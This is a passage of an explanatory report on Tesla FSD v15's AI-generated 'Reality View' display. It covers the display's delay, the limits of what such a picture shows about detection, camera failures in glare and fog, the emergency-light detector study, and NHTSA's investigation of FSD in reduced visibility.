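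The result looks like drone footage of the car, with buildings, trees and parked cars in place of grey models. The driver can move the viewpoint by dragging a finger. Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that arrows mark upcoming turns, including the exit the car will take from a roundabout. TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* also lists pins, blue lines and chevrons that show what the car plans to do. The feature runs only on cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, also called AI4.

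Many viewers assumed that Tesla had adopted a better game engine. Musk replied on X that it was "real-time AI video generation (no gaming engine!)", as quoted in enikos.gr's *«Καλύτερη και από το GTA 6»* (2026). He then gave an unusual amount of technical detail, which Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) summarises. Put in order, the process is:

1. A network that Tesla calls the Universal Vision Encoder turns the camera images into features 18 times a second.
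2. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) uses the features to steer, brake and accelerate.
3. A separate image model with about 1 billion parameters receives the same features.
4. The image model takes the last picture it made, adds random noise, and removes the noise again under the guidance of the features, which turns the old picture into a current one.
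5. It produces eight images at a time, and the screen plays them at 36 a second.

Starting from the previous picture keeps the scene steady. If the model started from pure noise each time, the same tree might look different in every batch.

Ordinary diffusion models generate each image by removing noise in dozens of small steps, which is too slow for a car. Musk called Tesla's version a "conditional mean-flow model". 钛媒体 connects the name to a method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT published in May 2025, in which the network learns the average rate of change over the whole process rather than the rate at each moment. Suppose a pixel's brightness has to go from a random 0.9 to the correct 0.3, falling at a rate of 1.2 during the first half of the process and then staying constant. A single step at the starting rate would overshoot to −0.3, but a single step at the average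 rate of 0.6 lands on 0.3.

Tesla also has a model of this kind that generates artificial driving video for training, and Musk described the one in the car as a much smaller version. The car's model uses half of one of the three accelerators on one of the computer's two chips. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the total computation is lower than for the old 3D graphics. That is plausible because the encoder does the heaviest computation anyway and the image model reuses its results.

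### About a second late

TechRadar puts the delay between the road and the screen at around one second, and Teslarati calls it a fraction of a second, but neither describes measuring it. Musk's figures allow a rough check. The image model spreads its work over four cycles of the encoder, or 222 milliseconds, and the eight images it produces take another 222 milliseconds to play. If the model uses only the features available when it starts, the last image in each batch is already about 0.4 seconds old when it appears, before counting the time the cameras and the encoder need. A total delay between half a second and a second would fit these figures.

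Musk acknowledged that the delay was "a bit high" and blamed limited computing power. He plans to feed newer features into the later layers of the image model while the model is still running, which he expects to cut the delay by about 35 percent. That would shorten a one-second delay to 0.65 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 9 metres during the delay instead of 14.

The delay affects only the picture, since the driving model doesn't wait for it. But a driver who watches the screen learns about a braking car or a child at the kerb later than one who looks through the windscreen.

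### Does the picture show what the car has detected?

Much of the press coverage assumed that the screen shows what the car perceives. BGR's *Tesla's New Feature Gives You A Virtual Reality View Of Your Car* told readers that the feature can help them understand how the car perceives the world. 钛媒体 reports that the image model and the driving model use the same features, and infers that the driving model has recognised any puddle or obstacle on the screen. But *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor*, from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, concludes from the same design that the car may have detected an object that never appears on the screen, because a separate model generates the image.

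The design supports the second reading, because the generated image is a side output, like the boxes that developers decode from an end-to-end network. The difference from the old display is clearest case by case:

| On the screen | Display drawn from an object list | Reality View |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist who is really there | The list contained a bicycle with a high enough score | The features probably contained the cyclist, but the driving model may not have used them |
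| No cyclist, though one is there | A miss, a low score, or a kind of object the display leaves out | The features lacked the cyclist, or the image model left the cyclist out |
| A cyclist who isn't there | A phantom on the list, for which the car may brake | An error in the features, or one that the image model made alone |

When a car's planner uses the object list, a bicycle drawn on the screen is direct evidence about an input to the planner, but in Reality View it is indirect evidence at best.

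A generative model also fills gaps with whatever is plausible, and the virtual camera's viewpoint creates gaps. Suppose the virtual camera is 15 metres up and 10 metres behind the car, with the delivery van 30 metres ahead of the car. The picture will include the van's roof and the road from about 9 metres beyond the van. The car's front camera is lower than the roof, so it has recorded neither. The model has to fill in that road from side views, earlier frames or what streets usually look like, and the filled-in part looks as sharp as the rest. If a pedestrian is standing there, the screen may well show empty road.

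Early users have already seen errors introduced by the image model itself. 钛媒体 reports from the first test drives that lettering on road signs drifts and changes shape as the car approaches, and Motori Magazine's *Tesla FSD v15* adds that kerbs and lane lines sometimes seem to warp. A warped lane line in the old display would have been a reason to worry about the steering, but in the new one it may be only an error in the image, and the driver has no way to tell.

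DaSilva's main objection in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) is that the screen shows an AI-generated picture rather than what the car sees. She reports that owners are confused about which objects the car detects. With the old display, owners could at least learn from experience that it drew motorcycles reliably and dogs rarely, but that knowledge no longer applies.

### The case for it

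Webnews' *Se hai una Tesla puoi attivare la "modalità GTA" sullo schermo interno* (2026) argues that a fuller scene makes the car less of a black box, and that misread objects, missing objects and late movements become easier to notice. This argument depends on the errors on the screen also being the driving model's errors, which is disputed. A weaker version is sound, because a network that can draw a fallen ladder without a stock model for ladders must have received some information about the ladder. Its picture can therefore reveal something about the features that a fixed list of models could not.

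Showing the planned manoeuvre is also useful even if the scenery is inaccurate. A driver who knows which exit the car has chosen can intervene before it turns. Nedelea thinks parking is the strongest example, because the driver gets a better idea of what surrounds the car and which space it is heading for. He describes a drive by the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt, who could see the chosen space but couldn't change it by tapping another. Merritt had to switch to manual driving, select the space he wanted and engage FSD again.

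Tesla could settle much of the dispute by running its recorded drives through both models and counting how often the picture omits a labelled pedestrian, how often it adds one, and how often the driving model responds to people missing from the picture. The release notes don't include these figures. Tesla also hasn't published a measured delay or, as 钛媒体 points out, the size or structure of the vision encoder. The company describes the feature as a way to "see & control what FSD is planning to do", which is a narrower and more defensible claim than saying it shows what FSD has detected.

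### The first week after the release

Replying to an owner on 27 November, Musk said an update one to two weeks away would let drivers tap a point in Reality View to send the car there, according to Motori Magazine. He also confirmed that they would be able to pick a particular parking space. The general release of version 15 is planned for December.

If drivers could tap the picture to choose where the car goes, the picture would affect the driving. If the image is a second old and the car is moving through a car park at 5 km/h, everything on the screen is 1.4 metres out of place, more than half the width of a parking space. Tesla could correct for this by storing the car's position with each image and converting the tap into a fixed point on the ground. It would be harder to correct for a kerb that the image model has drawn in the wrong place. The driving model would still have to avoid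 real obstacles on the way to the chosen point.

Other carmakers are interested, but not all are convinced. He Xiaopeng, the head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said such views matter most for development and evaluation, according to unwire.hk's *何小鵬談 Tesla FSD 實時行車畫面 稱技術不難要看算力花得值不值* (2026). He had only seen Reality View in online videos. He thought the technique wasn't especially difficult and that someone might do it better next year, but he questioned whether it justified the computing power and electricity. XPeng competes with Tesla, so he has a reason to play the feature down, but his point about development has some basis, because engineers, unlike drivers, have ground truth to compare a generated view with.

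Xiaomi showed something similar on 27 November. IT之家's *全新实景视图特斯拉 FSD v15 不再独有，小米汽车世界模型 2.0 实时渲染能力公开* describes a video that places a conventional display, a generated outside view and the front camera's recording one above the other. Xiaomi generated the outside view from data a test car had collected, so the video doesn't show that the model can run in a customer's car. But the layout is good because viewers can check the generated scene against the recording.

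### What experiments have found

Researchers had studied displays of a car's perception for years before Reality View. They usually measure trust, using questionnaires, and situation awareness, which is how well people know what is around the car and what is about to happen. A display works well if people trust the car where it is reliable and distrust it where it isn't, so more trust isn't necessarily better.

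Mark Colley and colleagues at Ulm University ran two online studies in 2021 on semantic segmentation, which colours each part of a scene by what it is, such as road, car or person. In one study, 32 people watched a simulated drive, and in the other, 41 watched a recording of a real drive that a segmentation network had processed. Colouring that appeared to lie on the scene, as in an augmented-reality windscreen, raised situation awareness while mental effort stayed low. The participants watched videos and could not take control of a car, so the studies don't show that the colouring would help a driver react in time. The benefit may also depend on where the colours appear, since colours on the scene draw the eye towards the road and a picture on a centre screen draws it away.

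In a 2022 online study of 216 people, Colley and another group of colleagues compared displays of what a car detected, predicted and planned, alone and in combination. They saw signs of overtrust in general. Participants rated the displays of predictions worse than the others. When they disliked a display, they also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the video showed the same drive. This suggests that a beautiful display could make the same driving look better, and Reality View is far more attractive than the grey models it replaces.

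In a 2025 online study with 117 participants, Jansen, Colley and colleagues let an optimisation program adjust the design of displays of what the car perceives, according to people's ratings. The method improved trust, acceptance, perceived safety and predictability without adding mental effort. Designers could use it to make a good system easier to accept, but it would work just as well for a poor one, because the ratings measure the display and not the car's perception.

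Displays of uncertainty have done better at helping drivers take over. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues in Sweden put 59 drivers in a simulator and had the car drive itself through snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. These drivers took control faster when they needed to than those without the display, but they trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away may be acceptable in a car that reliably alerts the driver to take over. In a Level 2 car, though, the driver has to notice failures that the software hasn't detected, and a reassuring indicator could make that less likely.

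Another simulator experiment from 2013, by Johannes Beller and colleagues in Germany, showed some drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the system's limits, yet they trusted it more than the other group. Helldin's drivers trusted the car less. Both results can be good, since a driver may reasonably trust a system more when it shows that it is uncertain, so a trust score alone is weak evidence of how well a display works.

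In 2019, Alexander Kunze and colleagues at Loughborough University tested a display that combined a stylised heartbeat with a number giving the system's uncertainty. Participants used it in a driving simulator while doing a visual search task. With the display, they matched their trust better to the situation, looked at the road more when uncertainty rose, and took over more safely, but they also reported a higher workload and did worse on the search task. The experiment concerned cars in which the driver may do something else, but a Level 2 driver also has to divide visual attention between the road and the display.

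These experiments also depended on the uncertainty signal being right. In a simulator, the researchers know when the automation will fail and can raise the number beforehand. A real car would have to derive that number from confidence scores, which are less dependable. Unlike the displays that helped most, Reality View shows no sign of uncertainty. A pedestrian detected with high confidence looks as sharp as one partly made up by the system.

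### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for Level 2 driver assistance in Europe and many other countries, but not in the United States. It requires the car to indicate whether the assistance is active and to warn drivers who stop paying attention.

Early in 2026, a draft amendment raised the idea of requiring cars to continuously display a model of the traffic, lanes and obstacles they perceive. Some countries' delegates worried that a detailed moving picture would draw drivers' eyes to the screen, according to *Tesla'nın sevilen özelliğine yasak geliyor* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Under the text that negotiators agreed on in January and the UN adopted in June, cars need to show only the planned manoeuvre. The text also explicitly limits more elaborate displays, according to the same article.

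The negotiators' choice fits the evidence fairly well. A planned manoeuvre is a short message that the driver can check against the road at a glance. A complete scene takes longer to check and duplicates the view through the windscreen. But a driver who sees only "changing lanes to the left" can't tell whether the software has noticed a motorcycle in that lane. The driver can find out whether one is there by looking in the mirror, which a supervising driver is supposed to do anyway.

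Reality View could conflict with these rules in Europe, and with a 2008 recommendation in which the European Commission asks for short, clear information relevant to driving and for limits on moving images unrelated to safety. According to Sözcü, no authority has made an official decision against the feature. It isn't available there yet because European Teslas run a separate branch of version 14 under a provisional Dutch approval from April 2026, and the Dutch authority has to reassess every significant update. Tesla could argue that the view is relevant to driving because it includes the planned path, but a regulator could answer that an arrow on a plain map gives the driver the same information.

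### Screens for people who aren't driving

A robotaxi's passenger screen can look much like a driver's display, but it has a different purpose. Waymo's screens show the route and a simplified drawing of the traffic around the car, and they let the passenger start the ride, ask the car to pull over or contact support. When the car stops for no obvious reason, the passenger can see the cause in the drawing, such as a pedestrian at the crossing.

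The passenger doesn't need to find errors, so the designers can set a high threshold and hide flicker without depriving anyone of a warning. The picture can still mislead. A missing cyclist may alarm a passenger who can see the cyclist through the window, even if the planner is already leaving room, and a tidy drawing may reassure someone whose car has made a mistake. The UN delegates' objection doesn't apply here, because a passenger can watch a detailed moving scene for the whole trip without making the car drive any worse.

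## When the cameras cannot see and the system does not notice

The driver's screen can show a lane as empty when the cameras can't make out a car standing in it. Low sun, fog, dust and darkness can hide a car from a camera. Tesla has therefore added software that should recognise when the view has become too poor and warn the driver. US regulators are investigating whether it does so in time.

### Why an unseen car looks like an empty road

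A self-driving car's cameras may have a good enough view of the road, a poor view that the software recognises as poor, or a poor view that the software treats as good. In the second case, the software can warn the driver, slow down or hand back control. The third case could arise when a car drives towards a low sun and glare hides whatever is ahead.

| Situation | Object list | Driver's screen | Warning |
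|---|---|---|---|
| Good view, empty road | empty | empty road | none |
| Good view, stopped car ahead | one car | one car | none |
| Glare that the software recognises, stopped car ahead | empty | empty road | yes |
| Glare that the software doesn't recognise, stopped car ahead | empty | empty road | none |

When the software doesn't recognise the glare, the list of detected objects, the screen and the warnings are the same as they would be on an empty road. Most detectors report objects and have no output for a stretch of road they can't judge, so they return the same empty result whether the road is clear or they can't see it.

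An overlay doesn't help much either, because it draws no box around the stopped car and the photograph underneath is washed out where the car is. The washed-out patch is the only clue, and a generated view may replace even that with ordinary-looking road.

### What glare, fog, dust and darkness do to an image

Each point on a camera sensor counts particles of light, called photons, up to a limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000 per exposure, and the back of a stopped car sends 3,000 photons to one point while the road beside it sends 2,000 to the next. The difference of 1,000 makes the car's edge visible. Then a low sun shines into the lens, and light scattered by the glass and by dirt on the windscreen adds 9,000 photons to both points. Without the limit, the counts would be 12,000 and 11,000, but both stop at 10,000, so the edge disappears. This is called saturation, and later processing of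 that frame cannot recover the edge.

The camera can shorten the exposure. With a quarter of the exposure time, the two points read 3,000 and 2,750, so the edge returns, but the difference is now only 250. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of the count, so the noise in this difference is about 76 photons. The edge is about 3 times as strong as the noise, compared with 14 times without the glare. The shorter exposure also darkens everything else, so a pedestrian in the shade may disappear from the image. For this reason, many car cameras combine a long and a short exposure.

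Fog scatters light on its way from the object to the camera, so distant objects fade towards an even grey. The share of an object's contrast that survives is roughly

e^(−3d / V),

where d is the object's distance and V is the visibility, here the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 100 metres, the van 30 metres ahead keeps 41 percent of its contrast, and a car at 60 metres keeps 17 percent. A shorter exposure can't correct this, because the contrast is lost in the air. Dust has a similar effect but often arrives as a cloud with an edge, and a car at 100 km/h can go from clear air into the cloud in a second.

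In darkness, too few photons reach the camera. If a person in dark clothes sends 30 photons to each pixel and the road behind sends 25, the difference of 5 is smaller than the noise, which is about 7. A network can still detect the person by averaging many pixels, because averaging n pixels divides the noise by √n. With the example camera's focal length of 1,200 pixels, a pedestrian at 100 metres covers about 120 pixels, and the averaged difference is 7 times the noise. A cat at the same distance covers about 11 pixels, and the averaged difference is about twice the noise. *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reports that Musk has named small, dark animals on grey asphalt as a main difficulty of driving at night, which fits this arithmetic.

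### Tests with damaged images

Researchers can't record every street in a dataset in fog, so they damage existing recordings instead. *RoboBEV* (2023) simulates eight kinds of damage on the validation scenes of nuScenes, including excessive brightness, darkness, fog, snow and faults inside the camera system. The human labels still apply because the street hasn't changed, so any fall in a detector's score comes from the damaged images. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), grades each kind of damage at three levels of severity. It tests 33 bird's-eye-view models, 30 with cameras alone and 3 with cameras and lidar, and covers occupancy and depth estimation as well as detection.

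Two of the eight tests imitate missing images. In Camera Crash, a fixed set of cameras delivers nothing. In Frame Lost, each camera drops out at random from moment to moment. A network with a memory, which carries its grid forward, can bridge most of these random gaps because they are usually short. If each of six cameras fails a third of the time, on average two are missing at any moment, but the front camera is missing at three moments in a row only once in 27 cases. The network can't fill the gap in the same way when the front camera stays dead, because the side cameras overlap with it only at the edges.

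A dead camera is the easiest failure to recognise, because a simple check can detect that no image has arrived. Glare and fog are harder to recognise, since the camera keeps delivering images that look like possible streets. Benchmarks of these failures measure how much perception gets worse, but not whether the software could have detected the problem. To measure that, a tester would also have to check whether the network's confidence falls wherever its accuracy does.

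Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A filter that adds fog evenly across a photograph hides a van at 30 metres too much and a car at 100 metres too little, so a network's score on such images may differ from its performance in real fog.

### Flashing emergency lights

Teslas on Autopilot have repeatedly hit parked police cars and fire engines. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, starting with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones (Digital Trends, 2026). In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars. The remedy aimed to keep drivers attentive, for example through more prominent alerts, but did not address why the cars had not braked.

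In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested one possible reason, the emergency lights themselves. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda with a blue and red emergency light, which was off for the first 15 seconds and on for the next 15. They ran four common object detectors on every frame. With the light off, the detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 0.9. With the light on, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In a similar recording, one detector's confidence was 0.98 in a frame without the light and 0.03 in a frame with it.

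In recordings with a blue light, the confidence scores rose and fell with the lamp's flashes about 1.3 times a second, the same rate a light sensor measured from the same kind of lamp in the laboratory. The scores also depended on the type of lamp. Across seven flash patterns with the blue light, one detector found the car in about 90 percent of frames even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue light, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4.

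The researchers added three tracking programs, but none kept track of the car through the weak frames. The length of the gaps may explain why. At 1.3 flashes a second, one cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. If the score stays below the threshold for half of each cycle, the car is missing for about 14 frames in a row at 36 frames a second, which may be longer than a tracker is set to wait. A self-driving car at 100 km/h covers 21 metres per cycle. It gets a usable detection in the other half of the cycle, so a planner that reacts at once could still brake, but one that waits for a steady detection might not.

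Darkness made the effect worse. In a separate test with a phone camera 5 metres from the car, one detector's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness.

In a sense, the low scores reflect the damage. But a car that scores 0.03 falls below any usual threshold and is left off the list, so the planner receives no information about the network's uncertainty at that spot.

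Feldman and colleagues say they had no access to Tesla's own detector. They tested networks trained on general photographs, using ordinary video, while Tesla says its driving software works on unprocessed sensor data. Their result makes the lights a plausible factor in the crashes but doesn't establish that the lights caused any of them. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but treated the problem as deliberate tampering with the surroundings, which its reward programme for reported flaws doesn't cover.

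The study also tested remedies. Existing programs that remove lens flare improved the images by the usual measures of picture quality, but they hardly helped the detectors and were too slow for driving. The researchers' own method added a flare filter and a second detector trained on night scenes with artificial emergency lights, then combined the second detector's results with the original's. With two of the detectors tested, this raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest by 0.33.

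A crash on 13 October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether such findings explain a real accident. Just before midnight, a Tesla drove past cones, flares and emergency lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and without the car's logs nobody can say whether its software failed to detect the patrol car in the flashing light, detected it and drove on, or wasn't driving at all.

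### Software that judges its own view

The software that detects a degraded camera view is a classifier, like the networks used to identify pedestrians. It takes in the camera images, or features computed from them, and outputs a score for how poor the view is. If the score is above a threshold, the car warns the driver or takes some other action. Like other classifiers, the software can make mistakes, missing bad conditions or raising alarms in good ones.

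Because bad conditions are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the error rates. Suppose the view is dangerously poor for 100 out of 100,000 minutes of driving.

| Threshold | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 90%, false alarms in 1% of good minutes) | 90 | 10 | 999 |
| High (catches 60%, false alarms in 0.1% of good minutes) | 60 | 40 | 100 |

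At the low threshold, drivers get 11 needless warnings for each useful one, and they will probably learn to ignore them all. At the high threshold, they get fewer than two needless warnings for each useful one, but the software gives no warning during 40 percent of the dangerous minutes.

A higher threshold also delays the warning. If the score starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 a second as the car heads into the sun, a threshold of 0.5 gives a warning after three seconds and a threshold of 0.7 gives one after five. At 100 km/h the car travels 56 metres in those two extra seconds.

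At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 125 metres to stop. The warning therefore has to come about four and a half seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at that speed. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the cameras can barely make out a stopped car at 100 metres, so a warning triggered by detecting the stopped car would always come too late. The software has to react to the fog, by slowing the car or warning the driver while the road still looks empty.

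Developers also have to decide what counts as a poor view when they label the training examples. It is better to label images by what the cameras missed than by how the images look, because a hazy picture may be good enough to drive by, and a clear-looking one may have a saturated patch where a car is. If a radar or lidar recorded a car that the cameras missed, the view was too poor. On the road, a disagreement between the cameras and a second sensor can also serve as a warning. A car with only cameras has to judge their view from their own images.

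### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in reduced visibility, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million Teslas and began with four crashes that NHTSA learned of through its standing order, which requires carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3s.

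That fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection. The timing suggests a link, though NHTSA gives only the dates.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers all cars with the software, an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings, where the system either detected no problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

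The last row of the table above covers this combination of an unseen vehicle and no useful warning. Losing track of a vehicle differs slightly from never detecting it. If the software was tracking a car and lost it in glare, the disappearance was a clue that something was wrong with the view, because cars don't usually vanish from the lane ahead. There is no such clue if the software never detected the car.

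Tesla later told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not the other six. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. NHTSA was also examining six more recent incidents. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures don't separate fog from sunshine, so they won't give a crash rate for poor visibility.

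### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The definition excludes conditions that the car can clear by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with headlights. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer cope or that they needed to act.

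NHTSA also asks for the metrics and studies behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime, including any on whether drivers still recognised that they needed to take over. Without the chime, drivers notice the alert only if they look at the screen, and yellow usually signals caution rather than a need to act immediately. Tesla may have had a reason for the change, for example that most of the alerts were needless and annoyed drivers.

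Other requests concern how accurately the system detects degraded visibility. For both the older version, "Legacy Vision Failsafe", and the newer "Vision Failsafe Ranker", NHTSA wants the counts of correct detections, false alarms, misses and good conditions correctly left unflagged, along with the threshold, any changes to it and the reasons. It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. In a separate request, it asks about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false alarms and the needless braking they cause, including what Tesla gave up in return. With these numbers, NHTSA could fill in a table like the one above with real values and see whether reducing false alarms had led to more misses.

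The agency also wants to know how much time passes between each step, from fog or glare coming into view, to the software recognizing it, to the alert, to FSD switching off. For each crash, it distinguishes between visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and alerts that the driver never sees. If the logs contain alerts of the last kind, the software had detected a problem without notifying the driver.

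For each crash, Tesla is to supply the video with and without annotations, a simulation of what the car's screen would have shown, and a drawing of the car's planned path and the other road users. The plain video lets an investigator judge whether a person could have made out the vehicle ahead. The annotated video shows whether the car's software had detected it, and the simulated screen shows what the driver could have learned by looking at the display. Because Tesla makes the simulation afterwards, investigators would have to check that it uses the software version and the detections from the time of the crash. Newer software might show a car that the old version missed.

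NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes either statement has little reason to watch for a yellow alert.

### Tesla's photon-counting claim

Tesla's main public answer to glare is a change in how its software processes sensor data. On an April 2025 investor call, an analyst asked how the cameras would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare does not blind them, according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said an image signal processor normally turns the sensor's photon counts into a picture, which washes out the image and adds noise. Tesla bypasses this step and gives the network the counts directly. As a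 result, he said, the car can drive almost straight at the sun, see in what looks like total darkness, and see in fog as well as people do or slightly better.

The claim about glare is partly sound. In the earlier short-exposure example, the two points read 3,000 and 2,750. If the processor brightens the picture to keep the shaded areas visible, so that everything above 2,500 turns white, the car's edge disappears from the picture but remains in the counts. If both points have reached the sensor's limit of 10,000, however, the counts are also equal, and bypassing the processor can't recover the edge. Bypassing the processor helps less in fog, where the air obscures the view, and in darkness, where few photons reach the sensor. The raw counts may keep a faint outline that processing would round away, but they still contain the noise from the light itself.

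Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) reported that Musk posted two images of the same scene in May 2026. One was washed out by the sun, and the other showed cars and lane markings clearly. The images show that the sensor recorded more than the ordinary picture displayed, in a frame that Tesla chose, but not how often the driving network detects cars in such frames. In Feldman and colleagues' tests, cleaner pictures hardly improved detection.

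Better data on this exist, but only Tesla and NHTSA have them. In July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting and asked it to keep the marked material secret, including measurements from low-visibility situations. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argues that competitors would benefit from the details. Two weeks later, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla wanted another answer kept entirely confidential, so no public version exists.

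A year later, in the July 2026 letter, the agency was still asking which cars and software versions use photon counting, how much it reduces glare, and whether it would have helped in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla had adjusted its degradation-detection thresholds for photon counting. That is a sensible question, because a classifier trained on processed pictures may misjudge visibility once the driving network uses different data.

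NHTSA also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* concludes that the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title, as Electrek partly admits. Musk told Electrek's editor that cameras with a high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, but that no such radar was available when Tesla decided to rely on cameras, and that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. Even a noisy radar might be useful for checking whether the cameras have lost a car ahead, which is less demanding than helping to steer.

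### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document, the crash videos and the trade-offs of reducing false alarms. The answers about the yellow alert and the classifier's error counts were still due in August. The analysis appears to be open, since Digital Trends' overview from after mid-October lists the March upgrade as the latest step. The analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026), or the agency could close it without one. If Tesla again asks for confidentiality, the public may learn the outcome without seeing the error counts or the videos.

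## What a picture of perception can prove about safety

NHTSA can ask Tesla for logs, crash videos and a recreation of the driver's screen. Most other people have only a picture, on their own car's screen or in a clip online. They tend to conclude from it that the car will respond to whatever the screen shows, that it has missed whatever the screen doesn't show, or, after months of pictures that look right, that the system is safe.

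### "The cyclist is on the screen, so the car will respond"

This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The cyclist on the screen comes from the detection of a real cyclist.
2. The planner receives the same detection.
3. The detection is accurate enough to act on.
4. A planner that receives an accurate detection of a cyclist in its way will slow down or steer around.

The cyclist on the screen could be a false detection, or in Reality View, something the image model made up. The driver can check by looking through the windscreen. If there is a cyclist on the road where the screen shows one, and the drawn cyclist moves with the real one for several seconds, the software almost certainly extracted something about the cyclist from the images.

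It is harder to know whether the planner received information about the cyclist. If the planner reads the same object list as the display, the developer has good evidence that a cyclist on the display also reached the planner. In an end-to-end network, boxes and generated views are only side outputs, so the developer has to run experiments that remove or move the cyclist to find out.

The position may also be wrong. If the software places the stopped van at 33 metres when it is 30 metres away, a planner that aims to stop 2 metres short of the van would choose a stopping point a metre inside it. Most such errors can be corrected in time because the software keeps measuring as the car approaches. If the error grows with the square of the distance, an error of 3 metres at 30 metres falls to about 30 centimetres at 10. But if the software detects the van late, the car may have no room left to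 correct its plan.

The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo are counterexamples to the last premise, since both cars had detected what they hit. Cars do respond correctly to thousands of drawn objects on an ordinary drive, so the argument is a decent forecast, but it is weakest in the rare cases that matter. If each of the four premises held 97 times in 100, independently of the others, the conclusion would hold only about 89 times in 100.

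### "The cyclist isn't on the screen, so the car missed the cyclist"

Here the premises are:

1. The picture includes everything the software detects.
2. The picture shows the moment that the viewer is judging.
3. Anything the software has detected appears in roughly the right place.

Driver displays leave out detections with low confidence scores and objects that have no stock model, but the car may brake for either. An engineer can avoid these omissions by drawing every output with no threshold, and a cyclist missing from that drawing is much more serious than one missing from the driver display. Even that drawing may be incomplete, because an end-to-end network may respond to features that no output layer turns into a box.

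A delay in the display can make it look as if the car failed to detect someone. If Reality View runs a second late, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second can step out from behind a van and be well into the lane before the screen shows anyone. If the person is still missing from the screen three seconds later, delay is no longer a plausible explanation. For shorter gaps, an investigator needs timestamped logs to tell a delay from a missed detection.

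Errors in position also affect engineers' counts of missed objects. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) matched detections to real objects within a limit of 2 metres, as is common on nuScenes. They point out that an object reported 2.1 metres from its true position then counts as missed, although a real planner might handle the error well. Some limit is necessary, but an object listed as "missed" in a table of results may have been detected in the wrong place.

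A supervising driver should still assume that the car hasn't detected a cyclist who is missing from the screen, even though that may be wrong. If the car has detected the cyclist, the driver has only covered the brake unnecessarily, but trusting the car when it has missed the cyclist could kill someone. An investigator who has to determine what the software detected can't rely on the same assumption.

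### "The display has looked right for months, so the system is safe"

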